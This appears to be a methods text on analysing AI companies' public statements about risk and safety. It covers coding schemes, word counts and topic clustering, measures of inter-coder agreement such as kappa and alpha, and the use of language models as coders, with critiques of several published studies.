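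Suppose an invented company publishes a page that contains only these four sentences:

> (1) We are building AI that will one day outperform people at most work, and we take that responsibility seriously. (2) The idea that such systems will turn on their makers is science fiction. (3) Criminals are a real danger, so we test every model for skill at cyberattacks before release. (4) Customers are responsible for checking the system's answers.

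The surveys' rule would probably classify this company as active because of its tests, and the results would not show that it had dismissed loss of control. The codebook below avoids this by coding each danger in a document separately. It also has separate codes for preventing harm and being accountable for it.

| Code | Rule | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | List every danger the writer raises, including those the writer denies. | Harmful outputs, misuse, security, loss of control, other |
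| Stance | Code each danger separately. Telling people to guard against a danger counts as accepting it. | Accepts, rejects, unclear |
| Action | Code only acts that somebody could check. "We take this seriously" does not count. | Current practice, promise, none stated |
| Prevention | Name whoever has the task of preventing the harm. | Company, user, government, other, none stated |
| Accountability | Name whoever must explain, pay or accept a penalty if the harm happens. | Company, user, other, none stated |

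The codebook also needs a rule for silence:

1. Read the whole document before coding any danger as "not raised".
2. Use "none stated" when the writer raises a danger but leaves out the action, the person who should prevent it or the person who must answer for it.
3. Use "unclear" when there is a relevant sentence that the rules cannot classify, and copy the sentence into the notes.
4. Use "nothing found" for a company only with a list of the places searched, the languages and the dates. If a relevant document is known to exist but is missing, use "not collected".
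5. Never change any of these to "rejects" or "no" later. The only exception is an attribute that consists of publishing something, such as open-source code or a safety framework, and even then the search must be complete.

Applied to the passage, the rules give this result:

| Danger | Sentence | Stance | Action | Prevention | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2 | Rejects | None stated | None stated | None stated |
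| Misuse | 3 | Accepts | Current practice | Company | None stated |
| Harmful outputs | 4 | Accepts | None stated | User | None stated |
| Security | None | Not raised | | | |

Sentence 1 adds nothing to the table, because it names no danger and "we take that responsibility seriously" does not describe an act that anyone could check. Coders are most likely to disagree about sentence 4. Its correct entry under accountability is "none stated", because it gives customers only the task of checking answers. A coder might enter "user" instead, reading "responsible" to mean that customers bear the loss if an answer is wrong. The codebook should include this sentence as an example, since companies often use "responsible" to assign a task without saying who bears the loss.

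A researcher who coded all 75 of De and colleagues' documents this way could report how often the last column is empty when a company has raised a danger. If it was empty in most documents from all three companies, the count would support De and colleagues' claim about accountability. If many documents named someone who must answer for the harm, the claim would be wrong, or true of only one company.

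## Counting words and topics

Coding a few hundred documents by hand takes weeks, while a program can count the words in them in seconds. The simplest approach is the dictionary method, which counts words from a fixed list, grouped by concept. Two researchers who use the same list on the same texts will get the same numbers. But a count of the word "safety" doesn't show whether a company is promising safety, scoffing at it or using the word in a product name.

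In *Competing visions of ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) combined this method with topic clustering to study what OpenAI published from December 2015 to July 2025. They examined how the company's use of "ethics", "safety", "alignment" (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and related words had changed.

### From web pages to yearly totals

Wilfley and colleagues collected all 424 articles in the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website. They also went through 180 of its papers and reports, and kept 30 that contained some form of "ethics" for close reading. They used all 180 to measure the word's frequency, since every one of the 30 contains it.

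They then turned the texts into numbers in five steps:

1. Remove footnotes, references, punctuation and digits.
2. Reduce each word to its dictionary form, so that "risks" counts as "risk".
3. Delete very common words such as "the", along with words such as "OpenAI" and "GPT" that appear all over this particular corpus.
4. Group related words into concepts, 75 in all. "Safe", "safety" and "safely" belong to one concept.
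5. Count each concept in each year.

The table shows part of the result for the website.

| Concept | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 30 | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 0 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Policy | 143 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Alignment | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
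| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In 2024 OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Over the whole period, only 16 articles (3.8%) contained any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced that OpenAI had hired Scott Schools as chief compliance officer, and the word appeared there only as part of his former job title at Uber.

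The last row of the table adds up to 16, the same as the number of articles, but if 11 articles used the word once and the other five used it two or three times, the total should be at least 21. Either this row counts articles while the others count words, or it leaves out forms such as "ethical". In either case, OpenAI wrote about safety far more than about ethics, but the two rows can't give an exact ratio.

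### Counts and rates

The monthly average for uses of "safe" and "safety" fell from about 57 to 46. The total fell more sharply, from 687 to 322, partly because the 2025 column covers only about seven months.

The number of times a company uses a word depends partly on how much it publishes. Suppose a company writes 200,000 words in one year and uses "safety" 100 times, then a few years later writes 1.5 million words in a year and uses it 500 times. The count has risen fivefold, but the rate has fallen from 5 to 3.3 per 10,000 words. The count shows how much the company has written about safety, but the rate is a better guide to whether safety has become a higher priority in its writing, because it accounts for the total number of words.

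Wilfley and colleagues report only counts for these concepts. Readers cannot convert the counts into rates because the paper does not give the number of words or articles in each year. The code is available, but calculating rates also requires the texts or the yearly word totals. Without those, somebody would have to collect the 424 articles again, and OpenAI may have edited some of them since. The rates also depend on whether the program counts the total words before or after cleaning the text. If cleaning removes 40% of the words, a rate of 5 per 10,000 becomes 8.3 for the same text.

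Comparing words within the same year avoids much of this, because a company that publishes twice as much will tend to use all its usual words twice as often. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" about nine times for every ten uses of "safe" or "safety". In 2024 it used "alignment" once for every 17 uses of those words. Growth in publishing can't explain that change, since the number of uses of "alignment" also fell. By 2024 the website's vocabulary was mostly about safety and risk, which fits poorly with one of the study's conclusions, that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a "safety and alignment" framing.

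Some researchers count the documents that contain a word at least once, but longer documents have more chances to contain it. Wilfley and colleagues found a form of "ethics" in 31 of the 180 publications (17.2%) and in 3.8% of the web articles. They concluded that OpenAI uses the word more when writing for academics or with them, but the gap could come entirely from the publications being longer. If "ethics" appeared at random, on average once every 25,000 words, in everything OpenAI wrote, about 4% of 1,000-word articles and about 18% of 5,000-word papers would contain it.

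### Words that change their meaning

The "policy" row in the table falls from 143 in 2017 to 10 in 2020, then climbs to 122 in 2024. Most of the early uses are a technical term from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. In that field, a "policy" is the rule the program uses to pick its next action. OpenAI did a lot of this research in 2017 and 2018, so the drop does not mean that it lost interest in rules and regulation.

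Wilfley and colleagues found this by looking at the neighboring words. The early texts contained phrases such as "policy gradient" and "train policy", and the later ones "usage policy" and "policy proposals". So the row combines a decline in one subject with a rise in another.

A researcher can correct such a row by reading a random sample of the uses from each year. Suppose 2 out of 50 uses sampled from 2017 are about rules for companies or governments, and 45 out of 50 sampled from 2024 are. Applying those shares to the totals gives about 6 relevant uses in 2017 and 110 in 2024. The raw count fell slightly, but the corrected count rose about eighteenfold.

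The count for "safety" needs the same check. It jumped from 30 in 2018 to 121 in 2019, then dropped to 27. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training programs to avoid dangerous actions. "Safety gym environment" was a typical phrase in that year's articles, so at least part of the jump came from the name of one product. Safety Gym was safety research, but repeating its name is not a sign of extra concern. References to a "safety and security committee" raise the count in later texts in the same way.

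### Grouping phrases into topics

A dictionary can only find what its author thought to include. Topic clustering works in the other direction, by letting a program group the phrases and leaving people to decide what the groups mean. Wilfley and colleagues did it like this:

1. Extract significant sequences of two or three words, such as "safety testing".
2. Use a language model to turn each sequence into a long list of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists, so each list works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions.
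3. Run a program called HDBSCAN, which looks for places on the map where many phrases lie close together. Nobody has to decide the number of groups in advance, and phrases far from any group stay out.
4. Read the phrases in each group and give it a name, such as "reinforcement learning policy".

Because this method works with phrases, it can separate the two senses of "policy" that the dictionary merged. This is harder with GloVe, which works with single words. *Past Influences, Present Ethics*, Jean-Pierre's master's thesis on OpenAI's blog posts and Sam Altman's interviews, used GloVe to find each word's "nearest neighbors", the words that appear in the most similar surroundings. These can show what OpenAI associates with "safety". But GloVe gives each word a single position, so a word with two meanings ends up somewhere between them unless the researcher analyzes each period separately.

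Wilfley and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of their topics. On the map of web articles, topics such as security, governance and transparency overlapped, while on the map of publications some topics stood well apart. They inferred that OpenAI's website combines many different concerns into a single idea of "AI safety". That may be true, but reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can make distant groups appear to overlap. The overlap would be better evidence if they had measured it before reducing the dimensions. The names of the groups also depend on who read the phrases, so clustering still relies on human judgment at the end of the process.

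### Tags on old pages

Companies sort their own articles by topic. In July 2025, 52 of OpenAI's Research articles carried the tag "Ethics & Safety", and 38 of its News articles carried the tag "Safety". Of those 38 News articles, 13 were from 2023 and two were from 2022.

OpenAI has changed at least one of these tags since publication, so they aren't a reliable record of how it classified its work at the time. Wilfley and colleagues used the Wayback Machine to show that the 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* was first filed under "Safety & Alignment". It now appears only under "Safety". They treat this as a sign that OpenAI uses tags to shape its public image, although a website redesign might also have reduced the number of categories. They give only this example, so it's unclear how many other articles changed. A count of current tags by year of publication therefore mixes old decisions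 with new ones, and a researcher who wants the original categories has to take them from archived copies.

### Studies of several companies

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Unlike the OpenAI study, it gives the total number of papers, which was 9,439 from January 2020 to March 2025. A language model classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

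The "all generative AI" papers add up to 8,261, which is 1,178 short of the stated total. That gap equals the number of safety papers, so either the category leaves them out or the total counts them twice. In both cases, safety papers make up a slightly larger share of the companies' research than of the universities'. The shares are about 15% and 12% if the category leaves them out, and about 18% and 13% if the total counts them twice.

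Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation", "hallucinations" and "persuasion". They found matches in only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect these risks. Universities were about three times as likely as companies to write about misinformation, but companies were twice as likely as universities to write about accuracy. The dataset also leaves out system cards, where companies often report tests for these problems.

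Citation counts were even more fragile. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they seem to have missed OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. With about 13,000 citations, it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

Missing documents can also create an apparent trend. Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to sort publications by title, covering 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share devoted to safety fell steeply at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not included, and listed 15 examples. Finke agreed to add them in a new version. The OpenAI sample is also far smaller than the 424 articles Wilfley and colleagues collected from the same website, so the two studies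 measure different things.

Another commenter objected that AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. If a company keeps that research secret but publishes its safety research, safety will make up a larger share of its publications than of its work. But *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies can also keep safety research secret.

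With so few companies and leaders to study, chance can also look like a trend. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored how far texts by seven AI executives endorsed a doctrine of technological supremacy, and found that five of the executives' scores had risen over time. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five out of seven would rise 23% of the time.

### Is a missing word a sign of ethics washing?

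Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found "significant ethics washing", by which they mean that a company treats ethics as an asset for its reputation and not as a limit on what it does.

This argument has some merit. OpenAI filed 52 articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven use any form of the word "ethics". On the website, the word appears mostly in stock phrases such as "ethical standards". Replacing "ethics" with "safety" may also change who gets to answer a question. Applicants might expect a say in whether a hiring tool treats people fairly, but if that becomes a question of "safety testing", the company's engineers can settle it themselves. The research record offers some support, since Strauss and colleagues found that work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities than at companies.

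But ethics washing is a mismatch between what a company claims and what it does, and this study measured only the words. Wilfley and colleagues themselves recommend that future researchers compare OpenAI's statements with its technical practices. A low count is also a strange sign of ethics washing, because a company that wanted to look ethical without changing its behavior would presumably use the word a lot.

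Other researchers have drawn a similar conclusion from the opposite pattern. *Rizika umělé inteligence v diskurzu technologických firem* (2026), a Czech thesis on 143 texts by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, starts by observing that these companies use the word "risk" very often. It concludes that they adopt their critics' language but leave out the criticisms that could threaten them. This may be right, and the thesis relies on close reading rather than the count. But word counts are weak evidence if both a high count and a low one can be held against a company.

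The counts also do not support Wilfley and colleagues' claim that OpenAI "increasingly omits" the vocabulary of ethics. OpenAI's web articles first used the word "ethics" in 2019 and used it most in 2024. The rate may have fallen if OpenAI's output grew quickly enough, but nobody can tell without the yearly totals.

OpenAI's choice of words may also reflect its researchers' training. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They compared each word's odds of appearing in the two halves and found very different vocabularies. For example, "injustice" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" almost only in the safety papers. Yet both groups worked on some of the same problems, including how to learn what people value and build it into a system. About 60% of the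 safety papers never mentioned the field of AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety. People trained in one field evidently write in its language, and OpenAI has hired many safety researchers. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind, but the two researchers released their data and code for others to check.

This explanation doesn't excuse OpenAI, because a company chooses whom to hire. But it means that an article can deal with an ethical problem without using the word "ethics". Wilfley and colleagues noticed that words such as "bias" and "discrimination" rarely appear alongside "ethics" in OpenAI's publications.

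A good next step would be to read the 45 articles that OpenAI filed under "Ethics & Safety" but that do not contain the word "ethics". Two coders could read them all in a few days. If most of the articles discuss bias, privacy or who benefits from AI, OpenAI was writing about ethics without using the word. If most discuss only technical failures, OpenAI was applying the ethics label to articles that did not cover ethics, which would support the charge of ethics washing better than a word count can.

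## Measuring whether coders agree

Suppose two coders sort those 45 OpenAI articles by whether they are about ethical questions or technical failures. One coder finds five ethical articles and the other finds four, but no article is on both lists. They agree that the other 36 articles, or 80% of the total, are about technical failures. Reporting only that percentage would hide that the coders never agreed on an ethical article.

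Raw agreement is misleading because coders who mostly use one code will often match by chance. Matching also gets harder as codes are added, so 80% agreement with ten codes is a better result than 80% with two (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007, *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*).

### Kappa and alpha

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for lucky matches. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures, gives the formula:

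κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here κ is kappa, and Pₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items to which both coders gave the same code. Pₑ is the expected agreement, the share they would match on if each coder assigned codes at random, in the proportions that coder actually used. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on every item, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

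For the 45 articles, the chance of both coders picking "ethical" is 5/45 × 4/45, and the chance of both picking "technical" is 40/45 × 41/45. These add up to a Pₑ of 0.82. Since Pₒ is only 0.80, kappa is −0.11.

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, based his alpha on disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. When two coders answer yes or no for every item, Dₒ is the share of items on which they differ, and

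Dₑ = 2 × n₁ × n₀ / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of codes from both coders together, n₁ is the number of yeses and n₀ the number of noes. In an example from Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two people judge 10 items and agree on six. Their 20 codes contain 6 yeses and 14 noes, so Dₒ is 0.40, Dₑ is 0.44 and alpha is about 0.1. They agreed on 60% of the items but did barely better than chance.

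Cohen's kappa works only for two coders, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number, allows for missing codes, and can give less weight to small disagreements on an ordered scale than to large ones. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed a candidate, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when smaller disagreements counted for less, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted the same.

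### What 363 matching scores are worth

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of its four authors each gave all 480 scores separately, and they agreed on 363 (75.6%). The paper calls this "substantial agreement" but does not report kappa.

About 53% of the final scores were yes. If each coder also said yes 53% of the time, the chance of two yeses is 0.53 × 0.53 and the chance of two noes is 0.47 × 0.47, so Pₑ is about 0.50. The estimated kappa is then (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51.

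The assumption may be wrong, because the authors settled the final scores after discussion and did not publish how often each coder had said yes. The table shows how the estimate changes at other rates.

| First coder says yes | Second coder says yes | Pₑ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 65% | 41% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.24 |

Kappa could not have been higher than 0.54. The two coders disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, so their rates of saying yes could differ by at most 24 percentage points, and no pair of rates within that limit gives a higher kappa. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61, so the paper's description of the agreement is too generous by that standard.

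In the second row, one coder is consistently more lenient, so nearly all the disagreements go the same way. Kappa rises even though the two coders apply the rules differently, which is why Hayes and Krippendorff object to it. Alpha stays at 0.51 because it pools both coders' answers before calculating chance agreement.

A single agreement figure for all 30 indicators can also hide indicators on which coders often disagreed. Every company received a yes for reporting its models' capabilities, which was probably easy to score. Wang and colleagues found it harder to judge what counts as protecting children. Krippendorff calculates alpha for one variable at a time. With only 16 companies, an alpha for each indicator would be unstable, but Wang and colleagues could have listed the number of disagreements on each one.

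The two coders also worked from the same collection of sources. Their agreement doesn't show whether another team would have found the same documents.

### The 0.80 rule and its critics

By Krippendorff's customary thresholds, researchers can normally rely on data that score at least 0.80, but can draw only tentative conclusions from data that score between 0.667 and 0.80. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for a text-coding program, reports his advice to reject data that score below 0.667 and to be stricter when a mistake could endanger someone's life. By this standard, the first round of White House scores was not reliable enough to use.

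These thresholds are conventions, and they conflict with others. Landis and Koch call a value of 0.65 "substantial", but Krippendorff considers it too low. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces the 0.80 rule to Krippendorff's remark in 1980 that correlations between two variables tended to be insignificant when the coding's reliability was below 0.80. Researchers use coded data for many purposes besides testing correlations. For example, an alpha of 0.70 might be good enough to show that most companies mention misuse, but not to rank two companies whose scores differ by three points.

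The pattern of disagreements matters too. Reidsma and Carletta simulated data with known correct labels, added coding errors and trained a program to predict the labels. Random errors did little harm, even when kappa was low. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the program learned to overuse it as well, and its measured accuracy was too high because the test data contained the same errors. When the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80.

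In a study of companies, a coder who always gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt will distort its comparison with xAI, even if alpha is high across all the documents. Researchers should therefore count disagreements by company and by code, and check whether they go in one direction.

Alpha is also only an estimate when coders test a sample of the documents. For their newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff repeatedly drew new samples from the coders' judgments and found a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the alpha of 0.76. They put the probability that the true value was below 0.80 at about 95%, and below 0.70 at about 1%, which gives readers more information than a pass or fail.

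### Rare codes

Companies rarely mention extinction, so coders can agree on almost every sentence and still disagree about which ones mention it. In this invented example, two coders read 200 sentences.

| | Second coder: extinction | Second coder: no extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: extinction** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **First coder: no extinction** | 4 | 188 | 192 |
| **Total** | 6 | 194 | 200 |

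The two coders agree on 190 sentences, or 95%. But Pₑ is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.93, so kappa is only 0.26.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) attributes this combination to one category being much more common than the other, and says it does not necessarily mean the coding was poor. Here, though, the low kappa reflects real disagreement. The coders marked similar numbers of sentences, eight and six, but agreed on only two of the 12 they marked between them.

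James describes an alternative measure, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one code dominates. For this table, it is 0.95. The value is high mostly because of the 188 sentences that neither coder took to be about extinction, so it would wrongly reassure a researcher.

Kappa is also unstable for rare codes. If the coders had agreed on two more of the disputed sentences, with each coder's total unchanged, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.56. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), an interview study, reports a kappa of 0.00 for a code with three instances and 1.00 for a code with one, which are too few instances for either value to be good evidence about the code.

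A larger sample helps, but a rare code may need a very large one. ATLAS.ti recommends at least 139 coded items to test for an alpha of 0.80 with two coders and four equally common codes. The same formula gives about 790 for a code that applies to 3.5% of sentences, as extinction does in the example.

Picking extra sentences that are likely to contain the rare code takes less work. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did this for a type of claim that made up 5.7% of its corpus. Half of its test sample were posts that the first coder, a language model, had flagged. The second coder, another model, confirmed 19 of those 50 and added none, and kappa was 0.37. That value applies only to the test sample, because flagged posts are much rarer in the whole corpus. For a rare code, researchers should always report how many items at least one coder marked and how many both did.

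### Which codes people can agree on

The table compares four kinds of code. The expected values are rough estimates from the studies discussed below it.

| Kind of code | Question for the coder | Agreement to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a named risk | Does the document mention biological weapons? | Above 0.80, with clear rules |
| Existence of a commitment | Does the company promise to test every model before release? | About 0.70 |
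| Strength of a commitment | How firmly does the promise bind the company? | Often below 0.667 |
| Sincerity | Does the company mean it? | Too low to use |

Coders agree well when the subjects are narrow. For *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two people classified AI incidents by area of use and ethical issue, and alpha averaged 0.94. Alpha was only 0.43 for recruitment, because one coder included cases in which AI had dismissed employees and the other put those under supervision. A codebook rule for such cases would have prevented the disagreement.

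Coders find it harder to agree on broad subjects. *Multi-Task Learning for Features Extraction in Financial Annual Reports* (2024) reports an alpha of just 0.43 for whether sentences from British companies' annual reports concerned environmental, social or governance matters. Almost anything about how a company is run could count as governance. "Safety" is similarly broad, so coders will probably agree more on which passages concern biological weapons than on which concern safety.

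Finding a specific statement in a document is moderately difficult. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two researchers checked 91 privacy policies for four provisions, such as how long the company keeps personal data. Their kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, reports 85.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.67. Coding commitments is probably at least as hard, because coders must also distinguish promises from hopes and descriptions.

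Agreement falls further when coders have to judge whether something is enough. For the White House indicators, for example, they had to decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. Wang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 works on misleading climate claims. Programs could identify climate topics almost perfectly, and often did well with keywords alone, but human coders agreed poorly on tasks such as separating specific commitments from vague ones.

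*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Three people marked claims about the future in IPO filings and assigned each to one of five subjects. All three chose the same subject for 91.2% of the claims that all three had marked. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and it leaves out passages that only some of them marked as claims, though deciding what counts as a claim may be the harder task.

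Coders should agree more often on how strong a promise is if they answer smaller questions about it. They can record whether it specifies an act, a deadline and a person responsible, and whether it contains an exception. "We will test every model before release" specifies an act and a deadline. "We aim to test our models where appropriate" specifies an act, but contains an exception, "where appropriate", that lets the company skip it.

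Sincerity can't be broken down in this way, because the text of a promise doesn't show whether the company means it. Calamai and colleagues found no dataset of verified greenwashing, so researchers can't check judgments of deception against known cases. Two coders might agree that a promise is insincere only because they both distrust AI companies. It is better to leave sincerity out of the codebook and compare the promise with what the company does.

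### Settling disputes by discussion

In the White House study, all four authors discussed the 117 disputed scores until they agreed. Discussion is a good way to correct slips, since a coder who overlooked a document will usually change her answer when she sees it. Discussion also exposes gaps in the rules.

But it does not show that another team would reach the same scores. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that settling doubts by consensus produces deceptively high agreement. The more senior or more stubborn person may have won the argument. In the White House study, the coders settled about seven of the average company's 30 scores by discussion. Those seven are worth 24 points out of 100, enough to change the order of many companies.

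Researchers should therefore publish the level of agreement measured before coders discussed their differences. If they rewrite the rules after the discussion, they should test them again on new documents, ideally with coders who did not help write the codebook, because its writers share an understanding of it that the text may not include. A researcher working alone can recode the same documents a few weeks later, but this is a weaker test because she may misread a rule the same way both times.

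Some disagreements between coders should stay unresolved. OpenAI admitted that the wording at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was ambiguous. If coders disagree about such a passage, coding it as "ambiguous" is more accurate than recording the reading they settle on after discussion.

Agreement is also the wrong test for some close reading. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, studies that apply a codebook need agreement figures, but studies that rely on the researcher's own interpretation do not. De and colleagues did both kinds of analysis. Their interpretation of Anthropic's comparisons with nuclear power doesn't need a kappa, but one would have been useful for codes such as "Developer Responsibility".

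### Why agreement does not prove validity

Coders can agree perfectly on a code that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. If the rule is to classify a document as cautious whenever it contains the word "safety", alpha will be 1.0, but a document that mocks AI safety will count as cautious. James notes that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement and recommends comparing the codes with outside evidence.

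The White House study gave a yes for watermarking images and audio to most companies that make neither. Two coders could apply that rule consistently, but the scores would not measure how much effort a company put into watermarking.

Coders can also make the same mistake or miss the same information. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), coders agreed on 89.4% of scores for 13 companies, leaving an average of about 11 of each company's 100 indicators in dispute. After seeing the results, the companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 indicators each, so the coders had agreed on at least eight of these, on average.

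## Using language models as coders

A language model can apply a codebook to thousands of documents in a few hours, and unlike a word count, it can distinguish a promise from a denial. It also makes mistakes, and there are too many labels to check by hand, so researchers have to measure its errors on a sample and allow for them in the results.

### The procedure

Human coders often learn rules in training sessions that are missing from the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for how statements about European Council summits assign credit and blame. Agreement (alpha) was 0.78 for the original trained coders, but about 0.43 for independent coders who had only the published codebook. A model also has only the written codebook, so every rule has to be in it.

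Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, recommend a standard order for the instructions: the task, a definition of each category, signs for and against it, boundary cases, and the form of the answer. In an invented study of safety promises, they might read:

A researcher can give a language model a passage from a company document and ask whether it contains a commitment, defined as a statement that binds the company to an act an outsider could check. Signs of a commitment include "we will", "we must", a deadline or a named test. Signs against one include hopes ("we aspire to"), single past acts ("we tested this model in May") and duties placed on users. "We test every model" counts in a safety framework, where it states a standing rule, but not in a blog post. The model answers "commitment", "no commitment"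 or "unclear" and quotes the words that decided its answer.

The work then has five steps:

1. **Code a sample by hand.** Two people code a random sample from every year without seeing the model's answers, and set half of it aside.
2. **Run the model on the other half.** Count its errors separately for each code and each year, because 90% accuracy overall can hide a model that misses half the commitments from 2018.
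3. **Read the errors and repair the codebook.** Tai and Li ask whether the written rule clearly supports the human label, clearly supports the model's label, or settles nothing. Only an unclear rule is a reason to rewrite the codebook. Changing a clear rule to fit a mistaken human label would raise agreement and make the measurement worse.
4. **Fix everything and test once.** Record the exact model version, prompt and settings, then measure the errors on the half set aside.
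5. **Label the rest.** Save every answer with its date.

### How well current models code

Early studies from 2023 mostly compared ChatGPT with paid crowd workers. Newer studies use better models and stricter comparisons.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the best evidence for using models as coders. The three researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerned fiscal policy, and drew 100 texts for each question. They each coded the texts separately, as did 13 models released between 2024 and 2026, using the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, the alpha among them averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha averaged only 0.28, and the same models agreed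 with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with each other mainly on the texts that divided the researchers.

The models did about as well as three doctoral students with no training in the codebooks. That is a weak standard, because agreement among the students (alpha) reached 0.667, the minimum for tentative conclusions, in only three of the 14 studies. Improving the codebook helped more than using a better model. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook, agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that. Two small models did worse with the rewritten codebook, which was longer.

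Models are much less accurate when they must choose among many similar categories. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026) tested eight models on election manifesto sentences that trained coders had sorted into 56 categories. The four stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, matched the human coder's category for 31% to 48% of the sentences and the broader domain, such as the economy, for 53% to 65%.

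The test may understate what models can do, because the prompt listed the categories with a few rules instead of the full handbook, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. People also find this scheme hard. In an older test on British and New Zealand manifestos, human coders matched the official answers only 47% and 60% of the time on average. Still, a researcher using a model should prefer several simple questions to one long list of codes.

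Individual labels were also unstable. For three of the model families, Li and Fang raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.7. This changed 24% to 36% of the labels but moved accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model's labels may therefore be good enough to estimate what share of thousands of passages belongs to a category, but a person still has to check any passage that a study quotes as evidence against a company.

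*ES-Trace* (2026), one of two studies closer to the subject of AI companies, used a model to score what documents about code-writing models disclose. Two people also scored 80 of the items. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes larger differences more, was 0.87 between the two people and 0.80 between the people and the model.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces how 710 commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks changed between versions. Zhu used a Claude model for the first coding, and two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. Both agreed almost perfectly with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material (alphas of 0.94 and 1.00). Agreement was much lower on whether the company had announced the change, partly announced it or kept silent (alphas of 0.59 and 0.60).

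Zhu was the only person who coded the documents, as the paper acknowledges. Zhu also rechecked the codes that disagreed with repeat runs of the first model, and changed many of them. Agreement on announcements then rose from about 0.70 to 0.85, but the runs had influenced the codes they were compared with. Two people coding the same 50 commitments independently would be a much better test, and Zhu has released the materials for it.

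### How the choice of model changes a conclusion

A model that codes most texts correctly can still lead a study to the wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,361 hypotheses based on 37 coding tasks from published research, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. It tested each hypothesis with human labels, then with labels from 18 models and several prompts. Even the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels in about 31% of cases.

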